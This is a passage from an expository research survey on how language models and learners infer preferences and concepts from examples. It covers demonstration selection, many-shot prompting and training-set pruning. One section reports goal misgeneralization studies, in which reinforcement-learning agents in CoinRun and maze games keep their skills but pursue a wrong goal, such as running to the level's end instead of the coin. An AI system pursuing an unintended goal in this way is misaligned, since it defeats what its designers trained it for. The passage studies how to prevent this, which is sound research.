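Bayes' rule gives the same result. Let V be the hypothesis that the user chooses by value and S the hypothesis that the user chooses by style, and suppose that under either one the user makes an out-of-character choice one time in twenty. Each example then has a probability of 0.95 under both hypotheses, so after n examples:

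odds of V against S = initial odds × (0.95 / 0.95)ⁿ = initial odds

A learner that initially gives V a probability of 30% and S a probability of 70% will still assign the same probabilities after 5, 20 or 40 examples. The examples do rule out the idea that the user is choosing at random. A random choice would match the pattern half the time, so each example favours "V or S" over chance by a factor of 1.9. The combined factor is about 25 after 5 examples and 140 billion after 40, so the learner becomes certain that something about the preferred assistant matters to the user.

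The flat results fit this calculation but don't show that the models were doing anything like it, since a model that ignored the number of choices would produce the same results. Models do learn from further choices in some other tasks. *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (Kim, Kovach and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT, Gemini and Claude models on choices between risky options, and the models' recommendations improved as they saw more of a person's choices.

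In theory, a single example that separates the pair should shift the probabilities of the two hypotheses, which forty confounded examples can't do. Suppose the user once picks an assistant that avoids harm and reports rarely over one that corrects errors and reports often. Like the Python request in the refusal example, this choice is nineteen times as probable under one hypothesis (here, V) as under the other, so the probability of V rises from 30% to 89%.

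This is a prediction, because Ashkinaze and colleagues did not include separating examples. In the closest experiment, the one with the ship dispatcher, Baines and colleagues trained some copies on documents about the charter or about profit, and a control copy on unrelated documents. After ambiguous demonstrations alone, the control followed the charter in 37% of the cases where the two motives conflicted. It did so in 77% of them when 2% of the demonstrations separated the motives in favour of the charter, and in 5% when the same number favoured profit.

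So separating examples can have a large effect in fine-tuning, though 2% was still 164 demonstrations. They may have less effect in a prompt. When Si and colleagues used separating examples for half of their 16 demonstrations, text-davinci-002 still followed the intended feature only about half the time.

The user might also care about both the value and the style. Let a be how much more the user cares about avoiding harm than correcting errors, and b how much the user prefers frequent reports to rare ones. The confounded examples show only that a + b is positive, but the answer to the test question depends on whether a is larger than b. If the learner has no reason to expect either to be larger, it should stay undecided however many of these examples it sees. One separating choice would show that a is larger, but the user might still want frequent reports from an assistant that avoids harm.

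### Instructions and reasoning

In the follow-up, Ashkinaze and colleagues told the models to base their predictions on the user's underlying values, and to favor those values when they conflicted with shallow preferences. This raised the average from 30% to 33%. The improvement was statistically significant for six of the nine models, but no model reached 50%.

This instruction should have eliminated the style hypothesis altogether, but it had only a weak effect. Part of the difficulty seems to be working out which value the choices express. When Ashkinaze and colleagues gave models the same task as the people in the first study and named the value the user preferred, the models picked the matching option 95% of the time. But style was still influencing the answers, because a model that ignored style and had no idea which value mattered would have been right about half the time, rather than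 33%.

Asking the models to write a short rationale before answering lowered the average to 25%. GPT-4.1 nano had the largest drop, from 35% to 21%. The rationales often mentioned the surface features, and Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that writing these features down increased their influence. A feature like frequent reports is easy to put into words, so a model can easily give it as the reason for a prediction even when it isn't the user's reason.

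### When style is what the user wants

A low score doesn't necessarily mean a model made a mistake. In the legal scenario, each assistant's reporting frequency is explicit, but the difference in values is harder to see because avoiding legal risks and correcting inaccuracies both sound like ordinary careful work. Someone who had seen only these examples could reasonably conclude that the user wants to be kept informed.

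Ashkinaze and colleagues concede that the perfect confound between values and style is a worst case that may not reflect how the two go together in real choices. They also accept that values are subtler than surface features and don't always guide what people choose, so the option that matches the user's value isn't always the reasonable prediction. Comparisons between models, or between generations of models, may therefore be more useful than the raw rates.

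They reply that models scored below 50% even when the instruction made clear what to predict. This is good evidence that models have trouble ignoring style when asked to, but it doesn't show that the models were wrong to follow style without such an instruction.

Some evidence also suggests that people's preferences about style are real. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares what people say they want from AI answers with what they reward, using PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people rated language models' answers. People's requests about length matched the weight they gave to length in their ratings. Their more abstract priorities matched the qualities they perceived in the answers, but on average were almost unrelated to the text features meant to represent those priorities. Estimates of what an individual cared about were also unreliable when based on a short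 history of ratings.

An assistant that treats style as the user's real preference may therefore often be right. How much harm a mistake does depends on what the assistant does next. Too many status reports are a nuisance, but a patient who hears only about family doctors could miss a specialist they need. In that case, it would be worth asking the patient, or including a specialist who explains things well among the options and seeing what the patient chooses.

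### What the model has read beforehand

If the choices fit two explanations equally well, the model's prior determines which one it learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) changed the prior by training models on documents that explained a set of preferences before training them on the preferences themselves. The preferences were about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie, and could come from a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or just a taste in cheese.

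One copy of Llama 3.1 8B read documents that attributed a set of cheese preferences to affordability, and another read documents that attributed them to attachment to America. Both copies then learned from the same cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first tended to prefer cheaper options in areas such as art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

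Explaining a value may not be enough if the documents never show anyone acting on it. In one experiment with a smaller model, Baines and colleagues compared documents that included worked examples of dispatchers applying the charter with documents that only described it. After ambiguous demonstrations, the copy given worked examples followed the charter 65% of the time, the copy given only descriptions did so 37% of the time, and the control copy did so 22% of the time.

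Ashkinaze and colleagues ask whether fine-tuning could get models to generalize by value. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) partly answer this in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. For each of 49 values, they collected 4,000 pairs of answers in which one answer clearly fit the value better, and trained models to prefer that answer. The models consistently moved towards the intended value in new situations where it conflicted with others. However, this training gives the model a value of its own, which is different from teaching it to recognize a user's values.

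### Learning to read a user's choices

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies models trained for that second task. A simulated user gives each of four flight features (price, duration, departure time and number of stops) a weight between −1 and 1. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and is then told which one the user prefers. An ideal learner uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the user's weights after each round.

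A user who picks a cheap direct flight over an expensive one with a stop could care about the price or the stop, just as the legal user could care about harm or reports. But if the user later picks a cheap flight with a stop over an expensive direct one that is otherwise the same, the price must matter more to them than avoiding the stop. Because the flights vary, the choices can gradually reveal how much weight the user gives each feature.

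Without special training, Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, agreed with the ideal learner's recommendation only about as often as chance, which is one time in three. Training it on the flights users actually preferred raised this to 69%. Training it on the ideal learner's recommendations, including the wrong ones, raised it to 84%. A likely reason is that the user's true choice in an early round depends on weights that the model can't yet know, whereas the ideal learner always recommends what the evidence so far supports. (The measure also favours the second model, since it counts agreement with the learner that trained it.)

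Both trained models did about as well when the earlier rounds came in a different order, as Bayes' rule requires. When the model trained on the ideal learner's recommendations disagreed with the learner, it usually leaned towards the learner's second choice. Tsvilodub and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity and found signs that the model trained on true choices had picked up more about the user's preferences than it used in its recommendations.

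Larger and more recent models can still be much worse at inferring some preferences than others. *AdaptArena* (2026) tests how well agents adapt to the user while carrying out tasks on websites. Gemini 3 Pro scored 90% on preferences about location and 85% on those about phones, but 5% on how a user likes to sort products and 0% on how they like to filter them. GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.5 27B scored roughly 60–70% on the first two and failed almost completely on the others. The agents often confused sorting with filtering. Here too, models did best with preferences that were plainly visible in what the user chose, though the test doesn't compare values with style.

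## Choosing demonstrations for a prompt

A developer often has far more labelled examples than fit in a prompt. Suppose a support team has 1,000 old messages, each labelled with the department that handled it. There are almost a trillion ways to choose and order four of them for a prompt. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Easier to Judge than to Find*, point out that testing each one would take a full run of the model, so developers rely on shortcuts. Most of these shortcuts pick new examples for every query (the case the model has to answer).

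### Similar examples

An early shortcut was to pick the stored examples most like the query. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, proposed it for OpenAI's GPT-3. An embedding model first turns the query and every stored example into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. A program then compares the query's vector q with each example's vector d:

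similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The program computes the cosine of the angle between the query's vector and each example's vector. It puts the examples with the highest values in the prompt, with their labels, followed by the query. A simpler method, BM25, looks for shared words instead of comparing vectors, and gives rare words more weight.

GPT-3 did much better with examples similar to the input than with random ones, even when it received fewer of the similar ones. It also improved as the pool of stored examples grew, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a close match.

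This method's weakness is that it ranks each example separately. If a customer writes that the company charged her twice and that she can't log in, the four closest messages could all be about double charges.

### Teaching a task or identifying it

Better accuracy doesn't show that the examples taught the model a concept. They may have taught it one, such as a company's own rule about which complaints go to the legal department. But they may only have helped it recognize a familiar task, as Si and colleagues suggested, or shown it how to format the answer. For example, a model trained on millions of film reviews can already recognize praise before it sees any examples in the prompt.

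Wrong labels should keep a model from learning a task from its demonstrations, but they may do little harm if the model only needs to recognize the task. In 2022, Sewon Min and others reported that models kept most of their performance when the demonstrations had random labels. This suggests that on standard tasks the examples mainly identify the task. Models can still learn from labels, however. In AmbiBench the labels were arbitrary letters, so the models could only have worked out the rule from how the examples used them.

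Štefánik and Kadlčík (2023), in *Can In-context Learners Learn a Reasoning Concept from Demonstrations?*, tried to measure the teaching effect on its own. They argued that random demonstrations seldom contain the reasoning a query requires, so tests that use them can't show whether a model can learn that reasoning. For a query with a double negation ("it would not be unexpected"), they therefore chose three demonstrations that also had double negations and compared the results with those from three random ones.

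They did this with four sets of questions and models up to the size of GPT-3. On each set, at least one model improved significantly, but no model improved on all four, and some got worse. Models with up to three billion parameters benefited slightly more often than larger ones, which may rely more on what they remember from training. Even this test doesn't fully isolate the effect of teaching, because a model that improves after seeing double negations may already have known how they work.

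A theoretical analysis by Tong and colleagues also treats demonstrations mainly as a way to retrieve tasks. In their account, examples lead a model to tasks that it met in training, or to similar tasks and combinations of them. They derive an upper limit on the model's error for a new prompt:

error on the new prompt ≤ O(κ^(L²)) × largest error on training prompts

Here κ is greater than 1 and grows with the distance between the new prompt and the training prompts. L is large when a small change to the prompt could change which task fits best. Clear examples reduce L, but they don't change the last factor, which reflects how good the model already is at learning from prompts.

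### Covering what the query needs

A developer can also use the model to score the examples instead of measuring similarity. She places each candidate before the query and measures how much it reduces the model's uncertainty about the query or the answer. Kweon, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning*, note that this takes a separate run for every candidate, so the support team would need 1,000 runs per message. This method also scores each candidate separately, so it too can choose redundant examples.

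Their own method chooses examples that cover the topics a query needs. GPT-4o first lists the main topics of each stored example, and a small network learns to predict topics from a text's vector. The researchers also estimate how often the model answers questions on each topic correctly without examples. The score of example d for query x is then a sum over all topics t:

r(x, d) = Σ need(x, t) × cover(d, t) / known(t)

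Suppose the customer's message is equally about billing and logging in, and the model already handles 90% of billing questions correctly but only 30% of login questions. An example that fully covers billing scores 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and one that fully covers logging in scores 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The login example goes in first. After that, the method counts only topics that a new example would add, so a second login example scores close to zero and the billing example comes next. This resembles the greedy method for finding a small teaching set, except that the examples have to cover topics instead of eliminating rival rules. (The full score also includes ordinary similarity.)

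The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B with each method.

| Task | No examples | Random | Most similar | Scored by model | Topic coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge | 64.7% | 63.5% | 65.6% | 66.9% | 68.6% |
| Science questions | 91.9% | 92.0% | 92.9% | 94.5% | 95.2% |
| Does this sentence answer the question? | 53.7% | 72.8% | 78.0% | 80.1% | 81.4% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 44.1% | 46.4% | 66.3% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
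| Medical questions | 58.3% | 59.2% | 67.9% | 69.0% | 70.2% |
| Legal questions | 87.4% | 93.6% | 96.3% | 97.5% | 97.6% |

Replacing random examples with similar ones raised scores by 1 to 20 points, and covering topics added another 1 to 3. All six tasks are familiar kinds of question, so the gains probably come mostly from helping the model apply what it already knows. In medicine or science, an example may also contain a fact that the query depends on, which is useful information but not a new concept.

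### Examples for agents

An agent carries out a task in many steps, so a demonstration can be the complete record of a similar task. Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, tested such records on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps for things like email, payments and shopping. To build a pool of examples, they had GPT-4o attempt the training tasks repeatedly and kept the solutions that passed automatic checks. They used solutions from earlier rounds as examples in later ones, and eventually more than 95% of the tasks had a solution.

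They then gave GPT-4o 168 new tasks, which came in groups of three variants. For pairs of examples, they measured how well each word of the task description matched its closest counterpart in the examples. They either ranked the examples separately by this measure or chose the pair that together matched the description best.

| Examples in the prompt | Tasks solved | Groups with all three variants solved | Average steps |
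|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 15.2% | 21.9 |
| One fixed example written by a person | 50.6% | 30.4% | 14.6 |
| One random solution | 58.9% | 37.5% | 14.8 |
| The most similar solution | 64.0% | 44.6% | 13.4 |
| Two, ranked separately | 64.9% | 50.0% | 12.2 |
| Two, chosen as a pair | 65.8% | 53.6% | 11.5 |

Most of the improvement came from having any example at all. Choosing the pair together solved fewer than two more tasks out of 168 than ranking the examples separately, and two more groups out of 56, so the evidence that choosing them together works better is weak.

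The agent probably learned something from the examples about how these apps work, as well as what a good solution looks like. It also did better on harder tasks that involved apps missing from the examples, solving 38.7% of them with a chosen pair of examples, compared with 33.6% with the fixed example.

Using two full records instead of one raised the average cost per task by 40%. Gupta and colleagues also tried adding short excerpts that matched the agent's current step at the end of the prompt, where text tends to have more influence. The excerpts usually helped and cost very little.

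### Order

Under Bayes' rule, the order of the examples makes no difference. But in work first released in 2021, Yao Lu and others found that order can make a large difference to language models when a prompt has only a few examples. According to Wang and colleagues, reordering the same examples can turn a correct answer into a confidently wrong one.

Testing every order quickly becomes impractical, since four examples have 24 possible orders and eight have 40,320. One alternative is to run the model on each example separately and combine the results, so the examples have no order. Reordering adds no information about the concept or the task, so the differences it causes only measure how unstable the model is.

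### Predicting whether a set will work

Wang and colleagues argue that it is easier to predict whether a given set of examples will work than to search for the best set. They gave models five classification tasks, with one random example of each class in the prompt. They tried many random sets for each query to measure how much the choice mattered. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B.

| Task | Nearly any set works | Depends on the set | Almost no set works |
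|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | 64% | 28% | 7% |
| Film review, positive or negative | 94% | 1% | 5% |
| Film review, five grades | 44% | 18% | 38% |
| News topic | 82% | 7% | 12% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 63% | 11% | 26% |

For most queries, then, the choice of examples made little difference. The left-hand column covers queries the model got right with at least 96% of random sets, and the right-hand column covers those it got right with at most 8%. The share of hard queries also depended on the model. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, almost no set worked for 26% of queries with Llama but only 10% with Qwen 2.5 7B.

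For the queries in between, it can be worth trying several sets. If a random set works with probability p, the chance that at least one of K sets works is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

If a random set of demonstrations has a 20% chance of working, ten sets have an 89% chance of including at least one that works. If each set has a 1.5% chance, that falls to 14%. The system still has to recognize a set that works, so Wang and colleagues trained small models to do so. One predicts how difficult the query is, and others evaluate random sets for it until they accept one or reach a limit.

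Averaged over the five tasks, Llama's accuracy was 66.4% without examples, 73.3% with a random set, 74.8% with BM25 and 77.6% with the judges. The corresponding figures for Qwen were 69.8%, 77.8%, 80.5% and 82.9%. The judges work only for the model and the kind of prompt they were trained on, and the method has so far been limited to classification.

These tasks are familiar too, though the five review grades come closest to a new concept. The line between "positive" and "very positive" is a convention, and one example of each grade does little to show where it is. Llama scored 46.6% on this task with random examples and 52.3% with examples chosen by BM25, perhaps because reviews similar to the one being graded show how the dataset grades borderline cases.

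### Hundreds of examples

Newer models can read prompts with hundreds of examples, and with that many it is hard to do better than choosing them at random. In *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash between 50 and 200 examples. On three of their four main tasks, as the number grew, random examples came to work almost as well as examples similar to the question being asked. On a task about choosing software tools, random examples helped, while similar ones were hardly better than none.

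Choosing examples by similarity loses its advantage as the prompt holds more of them, because the program uses the closest matches first. The hundredth most similar example may have little to do with the query. If the prompt has room for the whole pool, every method chooses the same examples.

The exception was a task with 50 types of question, where similar examples still did better than random ones when the prompt held 200 examples. Accuracy with similar examples had barely changed since 50 examples, while accuracy with random ones was still rising and closing the gap. This may be partly because random sets leave out some of the types. If all 50 types were equally common, a random set of 50 examples would miss about 18 types on average, and a set of 200 would miss about one.

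Choosing examples separately for each query also takes a lot of computation when prompts are long, because the system can store and reuse its computations only for examples that stay the same. Golchin and colleagues therefore kept a fixed random set and added the 20 examples most similar to each query. This matched or beat using only similar examples, with about half the computation for 50 examples and a tenth for 200.

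They also tried three tasks with a pool of only 100 examples. Repeating some relevant examples in place of others improved results by about 3–6% over showing all 100 once. Repeated examples can evidently affect a model's answer, whereas people mostly ignored repeated bracelets when deciding what belonged in a collection.

A fixed set of demonstrations can be better than a random one if it represents the whole pool well. In *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) used a small model to calculate each example's gradient, which describes how training on that example would change the model. They then looked for a set whose average gradient was as close as possible to that of all the training data. With 4 to 128 examples, these sets did modestly better than random ones, by an average of 4% on two models with about 70 billion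 parameters and by around 2% on five commercial models. The calculation only has to be done once per task.

By this point order hardly matters either, according to earlier work that Golchin and colleagues cite.

### Adding examples to a definition

All these methods assume that the examples add something. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested whether examples still add anything when the prompt already defines the concept. Their concepts were criteria for judging texts such as jokes, stories and peer reviews, for example whether a joke ends with a surprise.

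In each test, a model labelled texts using the name and definition of a criterion, with or without examples. A receiver, usually the same model, was given 30 of the labelled texts and wrote a rule to explain the labels. The first model then applied that rule to new texts. The score is the mutual information between the two sets of labels, which is how much information, in bits, one set gives about the other. Evenly split labels that match perfectly score 1, and unrelated labels score 0.

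Scores were low throughout. Given only the definition, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.043 bits, about the score of two evenly split sets of labels that agree on 62% of the texts. The table shows how much each kind of example changed the score. The last two rows come from one or two large models, and the others combine Llama 70B and Qwen 72B.

| Examples added to the definition | Criteria tested | Change in bits |
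|---|---|---|
| Up to five that moved a small model towards labels two large models agreed on | 236 | +0.002 |
| Six texts whose labels the definition had conveyed worst | up to 153 | +0.001 |
| Three near-identical pairs with opposite labels | up to 125 | +0.004 |
| Six chosen by Llama 70B to help the receiver | 48 | +0.028 |
| Four random texts with the model's own labels | 449 | +0.006 |

No way of choosing examples reliably beat arbitrary ones with the same kind of label. The figure of 0.028 looks better than the rest, but six arbitrary examples also raised the score on those 48 criteria, and the difference between chosen and arbitrary examples was within the margin of error. With only 48 criteria, the test could have missed a modest advantage.

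The random examples helped mainly by making the model less likely to answer "no" to every text. With the definition alone, Llama 70B answered "no" to every text for 121 of the 449 criteria, and with four random examples it did so for 92. The examples showed the model that some texts meet the criterion, which it could learn without understanding the concept any better.

In another version, which resembles the experiment by Min and others, the receiver passed on four labelled texts instead of a rule, and the model had to label new texts using only these. Llama 70B scored 0.030 bits, and still scored 0.025 after the researchers shuffled the labels. Labels mattered more in a test with a definition and examples that the model had written itself. When Spangher and colleagues swapped the headings for members and non-members, the number of criteria for which Llama answered "no" to everything rose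 to 202.

In the test with 236 criteria, 131 received no examples, because none improved the small model's labels enough to pass the selection rule. Their prompts contained only the definition, so more than half of the test compared the definition with itself. Another 58 criteria received only one example. The later tests used fuller sets of examples, so the overall finding is more convincing than this test alone would make it.

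A bigger problem is that in most of the tests, the model itself labeled the examples using the definition. If it had misunderstood the definition, its examples would repeat the mistake. The tests therefore measure whether examples help a model apply and pass on its existing interpretation of a concept. A developer who labels the examples herself can correct that interpretation.

One test did use true answers. Models had to decide whether a text was by a particular author, one of 12 who had written for the publisher McSweeney's. They saw either six texts by the author and six by others, or a description of the author's voice. For the largest models, accuracy averaged about two percentage points higher with the texts than with the description, below the five-point threshold for success that the researchers had set in advance. The models had to learn something specific from the prompt, and they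 learned it about as well from a good description as from examples.

Spangher and colleagues also did not test examples chosen to separate a criterion from its closest rival. The near-identical pairs had similar spelling, but a rival criterion could still give them the same labels. The results cover only creative and other qualitative criteria and may not hold for factual or procedural ones.

### When the choice matters

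A developer can test whether selecting demonstrations is worth the effort by running a sample of queries with several random sets. If the answers are nearly always right, she can skip selection. If they are nearly always wrong, she probably needs a clearer definition or a better model. If they change from one set to another, choosing demonstrations similar to each query gets much of the available gain with little effort. With a hundred or more demonstrations in the prompt, a random set plus a few similar ones is usually enough.

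This advice assumes that the pool's labels already support the right rule. Suppose the developer from the refusal example searches her original collection for requests like "How do I kill a Python process?" A search for shared words would find "How do I kill a person?", labelled "refuse". The most similar example would support the wrong rule, and no selection method could find the example she needs until she writes it and adds it to the pool.

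## How many rare and hard examples a training set needs

Suppose the developer adds the Python request, labelled "answer", to 10,000 requests that fit both "refuse harm" and "refuse alarming words". A learner that accepts only rules consistent with every example would have to reject "refuse alarming words". A neural network might not, because it could get that one request wrong and still fit 99.99% of its training data. So she needs to know how many such requests to add, and whether it would help to remove some of the original 10,000.

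### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which the player runs through a level from left to right, dodging enemies and obstacles, and the only reward is ten points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels with different layouts but always put the coin at the right-hand end. Getting the coin and running to the end therefore earned the same reward in every level.

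They then moved the coin to a random place. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The many training layouts had taught the agent to handle obstacles, but in none of them did getting the coin require anything different from running to the end.

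The researchers also trained agents on sets in which some levels had a randomly placed coin. When 2% of the levels (about 2,000) had one, the agents missed the coin much less often, and larger shares reduced the misses further.

Success rates in this game can be misleading because an agent that runs to the end will sometimes hit the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues measured how often this happens by making the coin invisible. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way reached the coin in 59.13% of test levels, only 3.63% better than the baseline. The difference may just mean the agent had learned not to get stuck or killed on the way.

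The training levels also fit a third rule, "go to the wall at the end". To test it, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall, and it ran straight on all 114 times it got there. But the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, had learned a different wrong rule than the part that chooses actions, even though both trained on the same levels. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, where the coin usually was in training.

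Moving the coin a short way during training can be enough to teach an agent to pursue it. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) placed the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and their agent learned to reach coins in any position. This worked less well in a maze, where Langosco and colleagues moved a piece of cheese around an area in the top right corner. The agent kept relying on the corner until the area where the cheese could appear was quite large.

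### Why a rare counterexample has little effect

Standard training maximizes an average score or minimizes an average error. Let α be the share of levels in which the two goals call for different behaviour. Then:

average score = (1 − α) × score on ordinary levels + α × score on separating levels

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the right and wrong goals call for different behaviour in a fraction α of the training levels. An agent with the wrong goal can be perfect on the other levels, so it loses at most α on average. If the coin is somewhere other than the end in one level in 1,000, an agent that always runs to the end loses at most 0.001. Training seldom finds the very best behaviour, so it may never correct such a small loss.

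Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a formal version of this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose training can end with any agent whose average score is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, at least one of those agents pursues the wrong goal. The theorem doesn't predict that training will produce such an agent, because that also depends on which goal the network learns more easily, a bias that acts like a prior.

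A Bayesian learner's choice between two concepts depends on how many examples separate them, not on what share of the training set those examples make up. Confounded examples fit both concepts equally well and leave the odds unchanged, so twenty separating examples shift the odds by the same amount whether there are a thousand confounded examples or a million. In an average over all examples, the weight of those twenty would fall from about 2% with a thousand others to 0.002% with a million.

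A network can fit every training example and still follow the wrong rule, because it can memorize exceptions. For example, the rule "refuse requests that contain alarming words, except the one about the Python process" fits everything in the developer's set. She could make such a rule much more complicated by adding many differently worded requests, but not by repeating the same one.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of levels that separated the goals from 0.001% to 10% in three maze games. Langosco and colleagues had not tried shares between zero and 2%. Ordinary training in Abdel Sadek's games produced the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in two games and about 1% in the third. A developer therefore can't rely on one fixed percentage. In the dispatcher experiment, too, the same 2% of contrary demonstrations had a much larger effect on the charter copy than on the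 profit copy.

### Training more on the failures

A developer who has only a few separating examples can make the learner see them more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this automatically by calculating the agent's regret in each level:

regret = best possible score − the agent's score

An agent that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and a lot when it is elsewhere. The training program stores the levels with the highest regret and reuses them, so rare levels that expose the wrong goal become common. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training gets an agent's worst regret to within ε of the minimum, its average score is within ε of the best possible for any mix of those levels.

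In the game with the cheese in the corner, every version of this method worked when 1% of the levels separated the goals, and some worked with fewer. The most advanced version calculated the best possible score exactly and made small edits to stored levels. It worked in all three games at every nonzero share of such levels that the researchers tested.

Developers usually don't know the best possible score, so they have to estimate it. In a game about collecting keys to open chests, one version of the training method used the highest score the agent had ever achieved in a level as the estimate. The agent rarely did well in the separating levels by chance, so this estimate was too low and made the agent's regret look smaller than it was. That version did worse than ordinary training.

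If the original set contains no separating levels, replaying levels can't help, although edits that move the cheese can create some. The method also requires the reward to be correct in these unusual levels.

### Easy and hard examples

Regret-based training concentrates on cases the learner handles badly. In ordinary classification, that can be the wrong choice when data are scarce, as Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues found in *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022). They studied pruning, or discarding part of a training set before training on the rest.

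Their mathematical model uses perceptrons, simple classifiers that multiply each input number by a weight, add up the results and answer according to the sign of the total. A teacher with weights T gives each input x the label y = sign(T · x). Another perceptron trains briefly on the labelled examples, and its weights J determine how difficult each one is:

margin = J · (y x)

An example with a large margin is easy because it lies far from the boundary on the correct side, and one with a small margin is hard. The researchers keep only the easiest or the hardest examples and train a new perceptron on them.

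The better choice depends on P/N, the number of examples available before pruning divided by the number of input values in each. When this ratio is small, it is better to keep the easy examples, and when it is large, the hard ones. Easy examples show roughly where the boundary is. A learner with little data needs this rough picture first, and would overfit if it had only the hard cases. With plenty of data, it can get the rough picture without trouble and gains more from examples that fix the details. (Khan and colleagues' reason for starting with clear cases was different, since their learner didn't know which feature mattered.)

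Sorscher and colleagues found the same switch when they trained an image classifier on pruned versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Earlier researchers had missed it, probably because they started with large sets and so always found that hard examples worked better.

In the model, doubling the number of random training examples halves the error. Keeping hard examples can make the error fall exponentially, but only if the developer discards a larger share as the original set grows. If she always keeps the same share, the error eventually falls no faster than with random examples. Sorscher and colleagues also saw signs of the faster improvement in image classifiers, but most of the ten difficulty measures they compared worked poorly on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs.

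### When the labels are unreliable

The advice to keep hard examples also assumes correct labels. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, analysed a similar model in which the labels may come from an inaccurate source. They compared keeping hard examples with keeping random ones, and found that a small set of hard examples was best only when data were plentiful and the labels came from a good source. In the other cases, the learner did best with all the data. A learner that must discard a given share of a large, poorly labelled set should keep the easy examples, provided their difficulty is judged well.

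In a test on ImageNet, one model labelled photographs to train another. Keeping easy examples worked better when the labelling model had trained on 160,000 photographs, but keeping hard ones worked better when it had trained on 1.2 million. In the second case, the result was close to that of training on the true labels.

Dohmatob (2026), in *Hard Way, The Only Way*, goes further and calculates the best set to keep. Let φ be N/P and p the share of examples kept. If the labels and the difficulty measure are perfect, and the learner minimizes squared error, its error on new cases is:

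error = arctan(√K) / π, where K = φ / (p − φ) × m₂v / m₁²

Here m₁ is the average distance of the kept examples from the boundary, m₂ is the average squared distance, and v is the variance of the distance. Such a learner is fitted to give every member a score of exactly 1 and every non-member a score of exactly −1. It can do this well if the examples are about equally far from the boundary, which makes v small. Examples are most crowded near the boundary, so that is where the thinnest band containing a given number of them lies.

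For a thin band near the boundary, K is proportional to p² / (p − φ), which is smallest when p = 2φ. The learner should therefore keep 2N examples, however many it started with. With 100 input values (N = 100) and a million examples, it keeps 200, and the formula gives an error of about 0.0023%, compared with 0.24% for the full set. The band should be close to the boundary but not touch it, because keeping the very hardest examples instead makes the error about 15% higher.

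This result applies to a linear classifier with a known measure of difficulty. Much of the improvement comes from fixing a weakness of squared error, because Sorscher and colleagues' perceptron already achieves the faster rate with random examples. When examples are scarce, Dohmatob finds that the learner should keep the easiest 54%, or all of them if the difficulty measure is poor.

Hard examples worked better than easy ones in one practical test, but the results suggest that a training set needn't consist entirely of them. In *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026), a translation model had to use the right technical terms. Replacing easy training examples with the same number of hard ones raised its accuracy on these terms from 78.7% to 89.9%. Making a quarter of the examples hard achieved 71% of that gain. A random sample did almost as well as the hard set, because the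 original medical texts already contained many hard sentences.

### Counterexamples and mistakes

These pruning studies measure a network's accuracy, not which of two rules it has learned. In the mathematical models, the input values vary independently, so the learner can't find a shortcut like "run to the end". An image classifier can become more accurate on photographs from the same collection as its training data while relying on the wrong feature.

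Pruning could still affect which rule a network learns. Suppose the developer measures difficulty with a partly trained model that has learned "refuse alarming words". The Python request will score as hard, because the model's rule gives the wrong answer for it. If she keeps only the easy examples, she discards this counterexample and is left with the confounded requests. If she keeps the hard ones instead, the counterexample becomes a larger share of the training set, much as it does in regret-based training.

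But a harmful request mislabelled "answer" will seem hard for the same reason. A program that uses only the model's error can't tell a valuable exception from a labelling mistake, so the developer should read the hard examples before discarding or repeating them.

### A thousand examples for a language model

Small training sets attracted attention in language modelling after Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,000 prompts and answers in *LIMA* (2023). The prompts covered a wide range of subjects, but all the answers had the style of a helpful assistant. This is a sensible way to teach a style, because the examples have little else in common. According to *OpenScholar* (2024), people judged the model's answers to be at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

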